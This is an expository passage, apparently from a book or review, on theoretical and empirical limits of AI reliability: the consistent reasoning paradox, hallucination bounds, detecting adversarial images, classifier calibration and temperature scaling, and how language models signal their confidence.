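Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, extended these results to questions written in words. They define an AI as any computer program, with unlimited time and memory. An AI reasons consistently, by their definition, if whenever it answers a question correctly, it also answers every equivalent wording correctly. An AI that is allowed to say "I don't know" may say so for some wordings, as long as it answers none of them wrongly.

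The main example is a patient, Jen, who can receive two chemotherapy treatments with dose rates $a_1$ and $a_2$ per second. She needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest time. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, she should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the first rate is even slightly higher than the second, she should have only the first. If the rates are equal, any split is optimal. This is the linear program again, with the difference between the rates in the role of $\delta$.

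A question can state a rate as "1/2" or describe a computer program that prints the rate to any precision we request. Each number then has infinitely many descriptions, and it may be hard to tell that two of them describe the same number. The paradox has five parts.

**Part I.** If each problem in the collection has just one permitted wording, some AI answers all of them correctly. Only one problem in the collection has more than one solution, so the AI can store the permitted wording of that problem together with an answer. For any other problem, it reads digits until it is clear which rate is higher.

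**Part II.** If the AI has to accept every wording and always give an answer, it will be wrong on infinitely many questions. The AI from Part I has stored only one wording of the tie, and no program can recognise all the others, because two rates that agree for a billion digits may differ in the next digit.

Bastounis and colleagues show how to use a given AI's own code to write questions on which it fails. In outline, the question sets $a_1$ to ½ and describes $a_2$ by a program that contains a copy of the AI and runs it on the same question. While the copy is running, the program prints the digits of ½. Once the copy answers, the program changes the number very slightly so that the answer is wrong. If the answer was the first treatment, the second becomes slightly faster, and otherwise the first does.

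According to Part III, no algorithm can detect all the errors from Part II, even with access to correct solutions. Bastounis and colleagues compare this to checking an answer to the request "name a prime number". If the AI answers 7 and the answer sheet has 5, we can't tell from the sheet whether 7 is right. The comparison is imperfect because we can test directly whether 7 is prime, whereas there may be no direct test for Jen's treatments. Part III also states that no randomised checker can be right with probability above ½ on every input.

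**Part IV.** An AI may give a correct answer that no AI can justify, meaning prove from the standard axioms of mathematics. Suppose the program for $a_2$ prints the digits of ½ while it searches for a contradiction in those axioms, and would lower the number slightly if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the rates are equal and "only the second treatment" is a correct answer. But proving that it is correct would require proving from the axioms that they are consistent, which Kurt Gödel showed is impossible.

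**Part V.** There is a consistently reasoning AI that is never wrong, provided that it can answer "I don't know". Within a time limit set by the user, it either gives a correct answer with a proof or gives up. It always gives up on the tie, and it solves every other problem if the limit is long enough.

The paradox has a fairly simple explanation. The AI in Part I avoids the only hard problem by recognising one stored sentence, and this stops working once the problem can be worded in a way it hasn't stored. An older argument uses Turing's halting problem. No program can always tell whether another program will stop, so any chatbot that answers all such questions must get some wrong. The paradox goes further because its problems are solvable when each has a single wording and become unsolvable when other wordings are allowed.

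Bastounis and colleagues also tried Jen's problem on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three solved one version and failed on another, and they couldn't judge a different proposed solution even after solving the problem correctly. These were single examples with models from 2024, so they illustrate the theorem but can't show how often models misjudge answers.

### Why an AI has to give up without knowing whether it should

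Bastounis and colleagues describe the AI in Part V with what they call an "I don't know" function. It takes the value 1 for every question that the AI will answer if it has enough time, and 0 for every question that it will never answer:

$$\Xi(q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the AI answers } q \text{ for some time limit}\\ 0 & \text{if it gives up on } q \text{ for every time limit}\end{cases}$$

For the AI in Part V, no program can compute this function exactly, because it would have to recognise every wording of the tie. But a program can approximate it from below. The program outputs 0 until the AI finds an answer, then switches to 1 and never needs to switch back, so a 0 may only mean that the AI has not found an answer yet.

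This is why the time limit is unavoidable. If Jen's two rates differ by $2^{-40}$, the AI needs a little over 40 binary digits to tell which is higher. If the limit allows only 30, it will answer "I don't know", although more time would have let it find the answer. If the rates are equal, it gives the same reply, and more time wouldn't help. The AI can't always tell which case it is in.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy AI that reasons consistently must be able to abstain in this way. They define "trustworthy" as never giving a wrong answer, a standard no doctor or engineer meets. A system that abstains when its confidence is low and is wrong once in 10,000 answers would not meet that standard, but could still be very useful.

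*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a paper on the reliability of reasoning models, adopts the "I don't know" function as something benchmarks should reward. It doesn't apply the theorem directly to language models, because it doesn't claim that current models reason consistently in the formal sense. Part II alone wouldn't require consistent reasoning, since it covers any program that accepts every wording and always answers, but it does require questions of unlimited length.

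Avoiding all false claims may also limit which problems a system can solve. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim but may abstain, and trusted if we assume that it is accurate. They prove that for any system that is both accurate and trusted, there are problems that a person can easily and provably solve but the system can't.

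Their proofs follow Gödel and Turing, and a similar example shows the idea. A program could ask the system, "Will this program ever stop?", then run forever if the reply is yes and stop if the reply is no or "I don't know". Either definite reply would be false, so an accurate system has to reply "I don't know". A person who trusts the system can foresee this and conclude that the program stops. But a program that used the person's replies in the same way would put the person in the same position, so the result is weak evidence that people reason better in general.

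### Better than a coin flip on average

Bastounis and colleagues write that an artificial general intelligence "cannot be 'almost sure'" of its answers. They argue that a checker is either completely certain or no better than a coin flip. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that is right 95% of the time, because it concerns a different kind of probability.

In the theorem, the question is fixed and the probability comes from the checker's own random choices. The checker must be right with probability above ½ on every question. If a randomised checker manages this for some set of questions, a program that uses no randomness can always reach the right verdict on that set. It goes through the possible coin flips, adds up the probability of each verdict, and stops when one total exceeds ½. Since no program can always be right on the questions in the theorem, no randomised checker can be right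 with probability above ½ on every one of them.

Bastounis and colleagues calculate that this conversion adds at most 1,800 characters to the checker's MATLAB code, and they describe the effort as very small. But the running time can be very long, because a checker that flips 100 coins has about $10^{30}$ possible sequences to go through.

A claim of 95% accuracy normally means being right on 95% of questions. A checker with no randomness might judge 95 out of 100 answers correctly. Its probability of being right on each of the other five is zero, so it fails the theorem's test despite its 95% accuracy.

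A checker for Jen's problem can be right at least 99.999% of the time, even though the theorem applies to it in full. Suppose both dose rates are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the checker reads each one to within $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth. The probability that it can't tell which rate is higher is less than 8 in a million. In all other cases, there is only one solution, which the checker can work out and compare with the answer it was given.

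The average is reassuring only if the questions come from that distribution. The checker may do much worse if an attacker chooses the rates, or if ties are common because hospitals prescribe round numbers.

### Failure sentences as long as the model

The theorem includes an unusually concrete bound. For any AI that always answers, and any whole number $N$, Bastounis and colleagues can write down $N$ questions that it gets wrong, each with a length of at most

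$$\text{length of the AI's program}+3300+\log N$$

characters, if the programming language is MATLAB. A trillion failure sentences would add only 12 characters to the bound for a single one. For a checker, the corresponding bound is the length of the AI's program plus the length of the checker's program plus 4,400.

For a large model, the first term matters most, because the failure sentence contains a copy of the AI. A language model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, has a program about two trillion characters long. If the model can read a million word fragments at a time, or roughly four million characters, the guaranteed failure sentence is about 500,000 times too long for it.

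Bastounis and colleagues reply that a true general intelligence can't limit the length of the questions it accepts. A person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of a string of zeros that ends in a 1, however long the string is, so a machine with a fixed length limit would eventually fail where the person succeeds. This may be a fair condition for general intelligence, but the failure sentence is still too long for the systems people use today.

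Their other reply is that the failure sentence only needs the code that handles basic arithmetic, typically a tiny part of the whole. That makes sense if an AI passes its calculations to a separate solver. A language model that does arithmetic itself has no such part to copy, because it uses the same weights for poems and sums. Bastounis and colleagues rightly point out that an AI may also fail on much shorter questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee those failures, so we have to test whether they occur.

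### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Other researchers have used similar arguments to prove that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept those proofs but dispute their practical importance. They were responding to those proofs, not to the Consistent Reasoning Paradox, but their objection applies to any claim that rests on infinitely many failures.

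An infinite set can have a very small probability. Suppose we pick a positive whole number at random, with a probability of ½ for 1, ¼ for 2, ⅛ for 3 and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the probability of picking one of them is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. If a model's inputs were picked this way, and it failed only on numbers greater than 20, it would almost never fail in use.

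Suzuki and colleagues define the hallucination probability of a model $h$ as

$$\Pr\big(h(S)\notin F(S)\big)$$

where $S$ is a random question and $F(S)$ is the set of acceptable answers. They prove that a certain training procedure can push this probability as close to zero as we like, whatever the acceptable answers are and however the questions are distributed. The proof makes these assumptions:

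- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions in use.
- There is enough training data. To know in advance how much is enough, we also need a limit on how often long questions occur.

The procedure in the proof is a "rote memoriser". It stores every training question with its answer, repeats the stored answer when the question comes up again, and returns an empty text for any other question. With enough data, it will have seen almost every question that people are likely to ask.

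If questions could use 27 different characters and nearly all questions were at most 20 characters long, the formula would require more than $10^{30}$ training examples. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without assumptions about language. They don't suggest that real models need this many examples, because real questions have patterns that a model can learn.

The reply shows that infinitely many failures need not matter in practice. But it gives no reason to expect an actual chatbot's hallucinations to become negligible soon, since the chatbot's training data contain errors and its users ask new kinds of questions. Suzuki and colleagues conclude, more usefully, that if hallucinations are a practical problem, we should blame the data or the algorithm and not a theorem about computability.

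If every stored answer is correct, the memoriser can also check its own answers perfectly by looking up whether it has seen the question before. If it returned "I don't know" instead of empty text, it would be trustworthy in the sense of Bastounis and colleagues. It would even count as consistent, because their definition lets such an AI return "I don't know" when a familiar question is reworded.

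### Detecting perturbed images

Many researchers have tried to detect the adversarial images discussed in earlier sections instead of classifying them correctly, because this kind of checking looks easier. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are closely linked.

A detector in his sense is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every perturbation up to size $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects the perturbed image. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

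Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ and never rejects an image. Suppose an attacker has moved a photograph $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ and produced $\hat{x}$. The classifier works in two steps:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches for any image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image.

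The search always succeeds, because the original photograph $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image $x'$, but this can't be far from the original:

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

Within that distance, the detector never gives a wrong label, so the label of $x'$ must be right.

Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If we send each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

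The new classifier may be impractically slow, since searching through all the images near $\hat{x}$ is intractable for a typical neural network. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. We should therefore be about as surprised by a claim to have built a very robust detector as by a claim to have built a classifier with the same accuracy at half the distance.

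He applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 was reported to have 75% robust accuracy against perturbations with a Euclidean norm of 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another was reported to resist changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. With changes that large, an attacker can often turn one digit into another.

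Most of these claims came from tests against a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for perturbations that fool both the network and the detector, and researchers later broke many of the detectors this way.

Conversely, we can turn a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting every image within $\epsilon/2$ of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector may reject some unperturbed photographs, so its ordinary accuracy can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

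Defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the prediction that detectors can handle perturbations twice as large as classifiers can, at similar robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

Tramèr's result concerns worst-case perturbations, so a detector that fails his test may still catch most ordinary blur or noise. The proof also requires that the size of two combined changes never exceed the sum of their individual sizes. This doesn't hold for the usual measure of an adversarial patch, a sticker that an attacker places somewhere in the picture, because two small patches in opposite corners can't be covered by one small patch. For patch attacks, detection could still be much easier than classification.

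## Why is a network more confident than its accuracy warrants?

A classifier gives a confidence with every answer, which provides some warning of its errors without a separate detector. If the confidence is too high, users will trust answers they should have checked.

### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram compares confidence with accuracy. We sort a classifier's answers into bins by confidence (0 to 20%, 20 to 40% and so on) and plot the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

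The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it as their main measure:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers. In one bin are 600 answers with an average confidence of 95%, of which 85% are right. In another are 400 answers with an average confidence of 70%, of which 68% are right. Then

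$$\text{ECE}=0.6\times|0.85-0.95|+0.4\times|0.68-0.70|=0.060+0.008=0.068$$

Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out. Suppose that 200 of the 400 less confident answers have 65% confidence and are right 78% of the time, while the other 200 have 75% confidence and are right only 58% of the time. With bins 20 points wide, both groups share a bin and the ECE is still 0.068. With bins 10 points wide, the groups separate and the ECE rises to 0.12. The wider bin also hides that the 75% group made more mistakes than the 65% group.

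Chance affects narrow bins more because they hold fewer answers. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 25 answers at 80% confidence, the share of right answers will typically be about 8 percentage points above or below 80%. The ECE counts every such gap as calibration error, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier will usually score above zero.

A low ECE is also little evidence that a system's errors can be detected. Of the invented systems in the first section, Flat has an ECE of 0 and Inflated has an ECE of 0.188, but a confidence threshold can separate errors from correct answers only for Inflated. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) therefore also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Lower scores are better, and both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart lower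 the score. The two systems score almost the same, at 0.160 for Flat and 0.162 for Inflated.

### Training keeps rewarding higher scores

Most classifiers learn by lowering the cross-entropy loss, $L=-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax share of the right class. With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin $m$, which is the right class's score minus the other class's score:

$$L=\ln\big(1+e^{-m}\big)$$

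The answer is right whenever $m$ is positive, but the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows and never reaches zero. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the last layer's weights larger, which doesn't change any predicted label.

A classifier might correctly label every training photograph and 90% of new ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that the margin is the same size for every photograph and negative when the answer is wrong.

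| Size of margin | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

The classifier is well calibrated in the first row, but further training moves it towards the third. Its accuracy on new photographs stays at 90%, while its confidence approaches 100%.

A single mistake on the training photographs would limit this growth, because larger scores increase the loss on a wrong answer. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves a general rule for any set of labelled examples. Multiplying the scores by a larger number always lowers the loss if the classifier gets every example right, but if it gets any wrong, the loss rises again once the multiplier passes its best value. Large networks often classify all or nearly all of their training examples correctly, so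 training does little to limit their confidence.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern in the image classifiers of 2017. They tested networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%. ECE grew as they made networks deeper or wider. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced ECE, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

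They also followed one network during training. In the later stages, its error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss rose, a sign that the probabilities it gave as its confidence had become worse.

Guo and colleagues say they can't claim that size or weak weight decay causes overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro also consider overfitting an incomplete explanation, because theoretical work on simpler models finds that calibration doesn't steadily worsen as a model gets larger.

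### Image classifiers since 2017

Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that newer image models were better calibrated, so higher accuracy doesn't have to bring more overconfidence. Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, may partly explain the improvement. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) found that pretraining at least halved the calibration error on every dataset tested.

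Mattei and Loureiro (2026) still describe modern deep classifiers as often overconfident. Pretraining doesn't always help. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) studied models of atomic systems trained first on less exact data and then on more exact data. On unfamiliar systems, the calibration error of one part of their uncertainty estimate reached about 80 within 100 rounds of the second stage, while models that skipped the first stage reached only about 14 after 300 rounds. Yet the pretrained models were better at ranking their predictions by likely error. Calibration can therefore get worse while error detection improves, at least in these models, which aren't image classifiers.

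### Temperature scaling

If training has made all the scores too large, the obvious repair is to shrink them. Temperature scaling does this with a single number $T$, the temperature:

1. The developer leaves the trained network unchanged and collects labelled examples that it has not trained on, called the calibration set.
2. The network computes its raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_C$ for each example.
3. The developer divides all scores by $T$ before applying softmax, so that the confidence becomes
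$$\hat q=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T}+\dots+e^{z_C/T}}$$
4. A simple search finds the $T$ with the lowest average cross-entropy on the calibration set. The developer then uses this $T$ for every future input.

For the photograph with scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, $T=2$ lowers the confidence from 67% to 51%. The answer is still cat, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the scores. The overconfident classifier with a margin of 4 in the table above needs $T=1.82$, which lowers its confidence from 98.2% to 90%.

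In Guo and colleagues' tests, this reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. Finding $T$ takes a fraction of a second. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, needs more than 10,000 adjustable numbers for 100 classes. It overfitted the calibration set and raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE to 25.49%.

The calibration set has to contain some errors. If the network labels all of it correctly, which can easily happen with a small set, the loss keeps falling as $T$ shrinks, and the method will push every confidence towards 100%. As a safeguard, Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting $T$ fall below 1.

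Temperature scaling is much less useful for error detection. With two classes, the confidence is

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|m|/T}}$$

For any fixed $T$, a larger $|m|$ gives a higher confidence. Margins of 1, 2 and 4 give 73%, 88% and 98% at $T=1$, and 62%, 73% and 88% at $T=2$. Changing $T$ doesn't reorder the answers, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does, and the risk-coverage curve is unchanged. The operator does gain a more meaningful threshold, because answers given 90% confidence are now right closer to 90% of the time.

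With three or more classes, changing $T$ can change which of two photographs gets the higher confidence. Suppose one photograph has scores of 1, 0 and −10, and another has scores of 2, 0 and 0. At $T=1$ their confidences are 73% and 79%, while at $T=2$ they are 62% and 58%. But $T$ isn't chosen to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, so any improvement in error detection is luck. This fits the dispute described in the first section over whether calibration methods help or harm error detection.

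### When the data change

A temperature that suits one set of photographs may not suit another. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues used Hendrycks and Dietterich's distortions to make 80 corrupted versions each of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They also corrupted a dataset of online advertisements. The table gives the spread of the ECE across the corrupted versions.

| Data | Temperature scaling? | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
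|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | No | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Online advertisements | No | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Online advertisements | Yes | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |

On a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of at least 28.8 percentage points. Temperature scaling reduced this gap but still left it at 18 points or more on a quarter of the versions. Guo and colleagues tested other networks on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, and after temperature scaling the average gap (ECE) was below one point for all of them. On the advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse.

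Accuracy fell as the distortions got stronger, while the calibration error grew, probably because confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on clear photographs and its average confidence is also 95%. If fog lowers its accuracy to 60% but its confidence only to 85%, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Training on clear photographs does not penalize the network for being overconfident in fog.

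Doubling the number of filters in each layer didn't improve calibration under medium or strong distortion, but averaging the predictions of several networks (discussed in a later section) helped.

### Far from the training data

The gap can be even larger when an input resembles nothing in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if we multiply almost any input by a large enough number, a ReLU network's confidence comes as close to 100% as we like. The proof takes four steps:

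1. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and while this pattern stays the same, every score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and the scores are linear within each.
2. Take an input $x$ and move outwards along the ray $\alpha x$ by increasing $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the ray can't leave one and come back later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in the same one forever.
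3. In that last region, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed and $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ is the sum of the inputs weighted by $v_k$. Let $k^*$ be the class whose score grows fastest. Its lead over another class $l$ is
$$D_l(\alpha)=\alpha\,\langle v_{k^*}-v_l,\,x\rangle+a_{k^*}-a_l$$
which grows without limit.
4. The softmax confidence in class $k^*$ is
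$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}e^{-D_l(\alpha)}}$$
Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

For example, with two classes and a lead of $0.5\alpha-1$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha=4$, 98% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.99% at $\alpha=20$. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because the lead still grows without limit after it is divided by $T$, only more slowly. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same weights $v_k$ in any region, which is almost certain to hold for a normally trained network. The exceptions allowed by the word "almost" are rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth.

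The theorem doesn't strictly apply to photographs, because their pixel values can't exceed 1 and so can't be multiplied without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they multiplied images of random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range, and the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

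The result was milder for real images from an unfamiliar dataset. The same network had an average confidence of 94.9% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 80% on pictures of house numbers, although none of its ten classes is a number. Ovadia and colleagues found a similar problem with classifiers of bacterial DNA. They tested the classifiers on a mix of the ten classes of bacteria they had been trained on and 60 they had not seen in training, for which any answer would be wrong. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

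Some kinds of classifier don't have this problem. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on how close an input is to the training examples, has only chance-level confidence far from those examples. But they left open how to achieve the same for the ReLU networks that developers normally use.

### Wrong and confident under attack

A network computes its label and its confidence from the same scores, and these scores depend on the fragile features described earlier. A perturbation that changes the label can therefore also make the network confident in the new label. Such adversarial examples can lie very close to the training data, so distance from that data can't explain the network's confidence in them.

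Suppose a network with two classes is roughly linear near a photograph and labels it "cat" with a margin of 3, or 95% confidence. If changing each pixel by 0.01 reduces the margin to zero, changing each by 0.02 reduces it to −3, and the network labels the photograph "dog" with 95% confidence. So in this simple case, an attacker can make the wrong answer as confident as the right one was by doubling the perturbation needed to flip the label.

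In Hein and colleagues' tests, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 94.9% on ordinary photographs and 100.0% on adversarial ones, in which each pixel was changed by up to 0.1. A randomly chosen ordinary photograph had only a 3.4% chance of receiving higher confidence than a randomly chosen adversarial one, compared with 50% if confidence were unrelated to the kind of photograph. An operator who rejected answers with low confidence would therefore mostly reject ordinary photographs. Rejecting answers with unusually high confidence wouldn't be safe either, because an attacker could use a smaller perturbation that kept confidence at a normal level.

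### Training on random noise first

"Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration", published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026, presents a method that changes how training starts. KAIST, a South Korean university, publicised the method in a press release titled "AI Learns to Say 'I'm Not Sure'". An earlier preprint by the same first author, "Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration" (Cheon and Paik, 2024), describes the approach.

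Developers normally start with random weights. Cheon and Paik found that, even before training, such a network favours some classes and is more confident than it should be. They therefore add a warm-up phase, in which the network receives images made of random pixels, paired with random labels, at each step. They then train it on real photographs in the ordinary way.

The network can't learn to predict random labels, but it can learn not to be confident. With ten equally likely classes and the cross-entropy loss, the expected loss is

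$$-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\ln p_k$$

which is lowest when every $p_k$ is 10%. The loss is then about 2.3, compared with 4.2 for a network that gives 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others. Warm-up therefore pushes the confidence down to chance level, and during later training it rises roughly in step with accuracy.

Cheon and Paik tested networks with two to six layers, using 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The warm-up reduced the ECE at every depth and amount of data, most clearly for deep networks with few photographs. In their main comparison, with ten networks of each kind, the warmed-up networks' average confidence was not statistically distinguishable from their accuracy. These networks were also more accurate and less confident about pictures of house numbers.

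The results are encouraging for a method that needs little computation, but they come from small networks. KAIST expects the method to be useful for initializing nearly all deep-learning models, though Cheon and Paik acknowledge in the preprint that their tasks were simple and that they had not tested it in real applications. They also call random starting weights the underlying cause of miscalibration. Their experiments show that starting weights matter, but not that the other causes are unimportant. For example, the cross-entropy loss still rewards higher scores if training continues long after a network has got every example right.

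House numbers may also be an easy test. Hein and colleagues had earlier mixed in noise images throughout training and penalised confident answers to them. This lowered their CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 33%, but its confidence stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images. Training on noise can make a network less confident about images unlike any photograph, but it may barely reduce confidence about unfamiliar objects in normal photographs, which are more likely to turn up in use.

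## Do language models know when they are wrong?

Like an image classifier, a language model has softmax scores that can serve as its confidence, one for each token (a word or word fragment) it could write next. Researchers can also look for signs of an error in the model's stated confidence, the agreement among several of its answers to the same question, and the numbers the network computes internally. They can test whether a model "knows" it is wrong in the sense that at least one of these signals tends to differ between its wrong answers and its right ones.

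### Four ways to measure a model's confidence

Token probabilities require the least extra computation of any confidence measure, because the model calculates them anyway. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter, so the probability of that letter serves as the model's confidence. Confidence in longer answers is harder to measure, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. If it gives 40% to "Canberra", 35% to "It's Canberra" and 25% to "The capital is Canberra", no wording gets more than 40%, although all three name the same city. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) points out that the method also requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which chatbot users often don't have.

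Users can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, but the reply is just more generated text. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that models are highly overconfident when they give such numbers. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested models that could decline to answer and found that their stated confidence predicted whether they would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

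To measure agreement, we ask the same question several times and let the model pick its tokens at random. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, solves the problem of different wordings by sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning. Another language model does the sorting, by judging whether each of two answers implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy in its simplest form is

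$$-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

It is zero when all answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings. The second row of this table contains real answers from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday. The other rows are invented.

| Question | Three answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
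|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" | 1.10 | 0 |
| Adam Kalai's birthday | 3 July, 15 June, 1 January | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Capital of Australia | "Sydney", "Sydney", "Sydney" | 0 | 0 |

Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three dates are wrong, as the high semantic entropy suggests. But semantic entropy does not reveal that "Sydney" is wrong. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* makes the same objection, that repeating a prompt measures a model's self-confidence and a model can be confidently wrong. Disagreement can also mislead, since three different answers to "Name a city in Australia" can all be right. Generating many answers also takes more computing power than generating one.

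A probe is a small formula that researchers fit to a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes a question. They record the activations $h$ for many questions, note how well the model answers each one, and choose weights $v$ so that

$$\sigma(v\cdot h)$$

is near 1 for questions the model gets right and near 0 for those it gets wrong. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe needs access to the network's interior and a set of questions with known answers, and it may work less well on questions unlike those.

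### Calibration before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could partly predict whether they would answer a question correctly, though less reliably on new kinds of tasks. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that after pretraining on text, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards the model for preferred answers.

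Pretraining produces good calibration even though it uses the same cross-entropy loss that makes image classifiers overconfident. Classifiers become overconfident when they get every training example right, and no model can predict every next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues make a related argument that if a model's probabilities for the more likely texts are too high or too low overall, rescaling them would reduce the loss, so training that can make such an adjustment should remove most of the mismatch. Reinforcement learning optimizes a different objective, so it may not correct these errors.

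### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, also proved that a pretrained model can be calibrated and still produce falsehoods, even if it was trained only on true text. A revised version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Their proof turns the language model into a judge. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The judge receives a list in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are random errors. It accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The theorem links the judge's mistakes to the model's:

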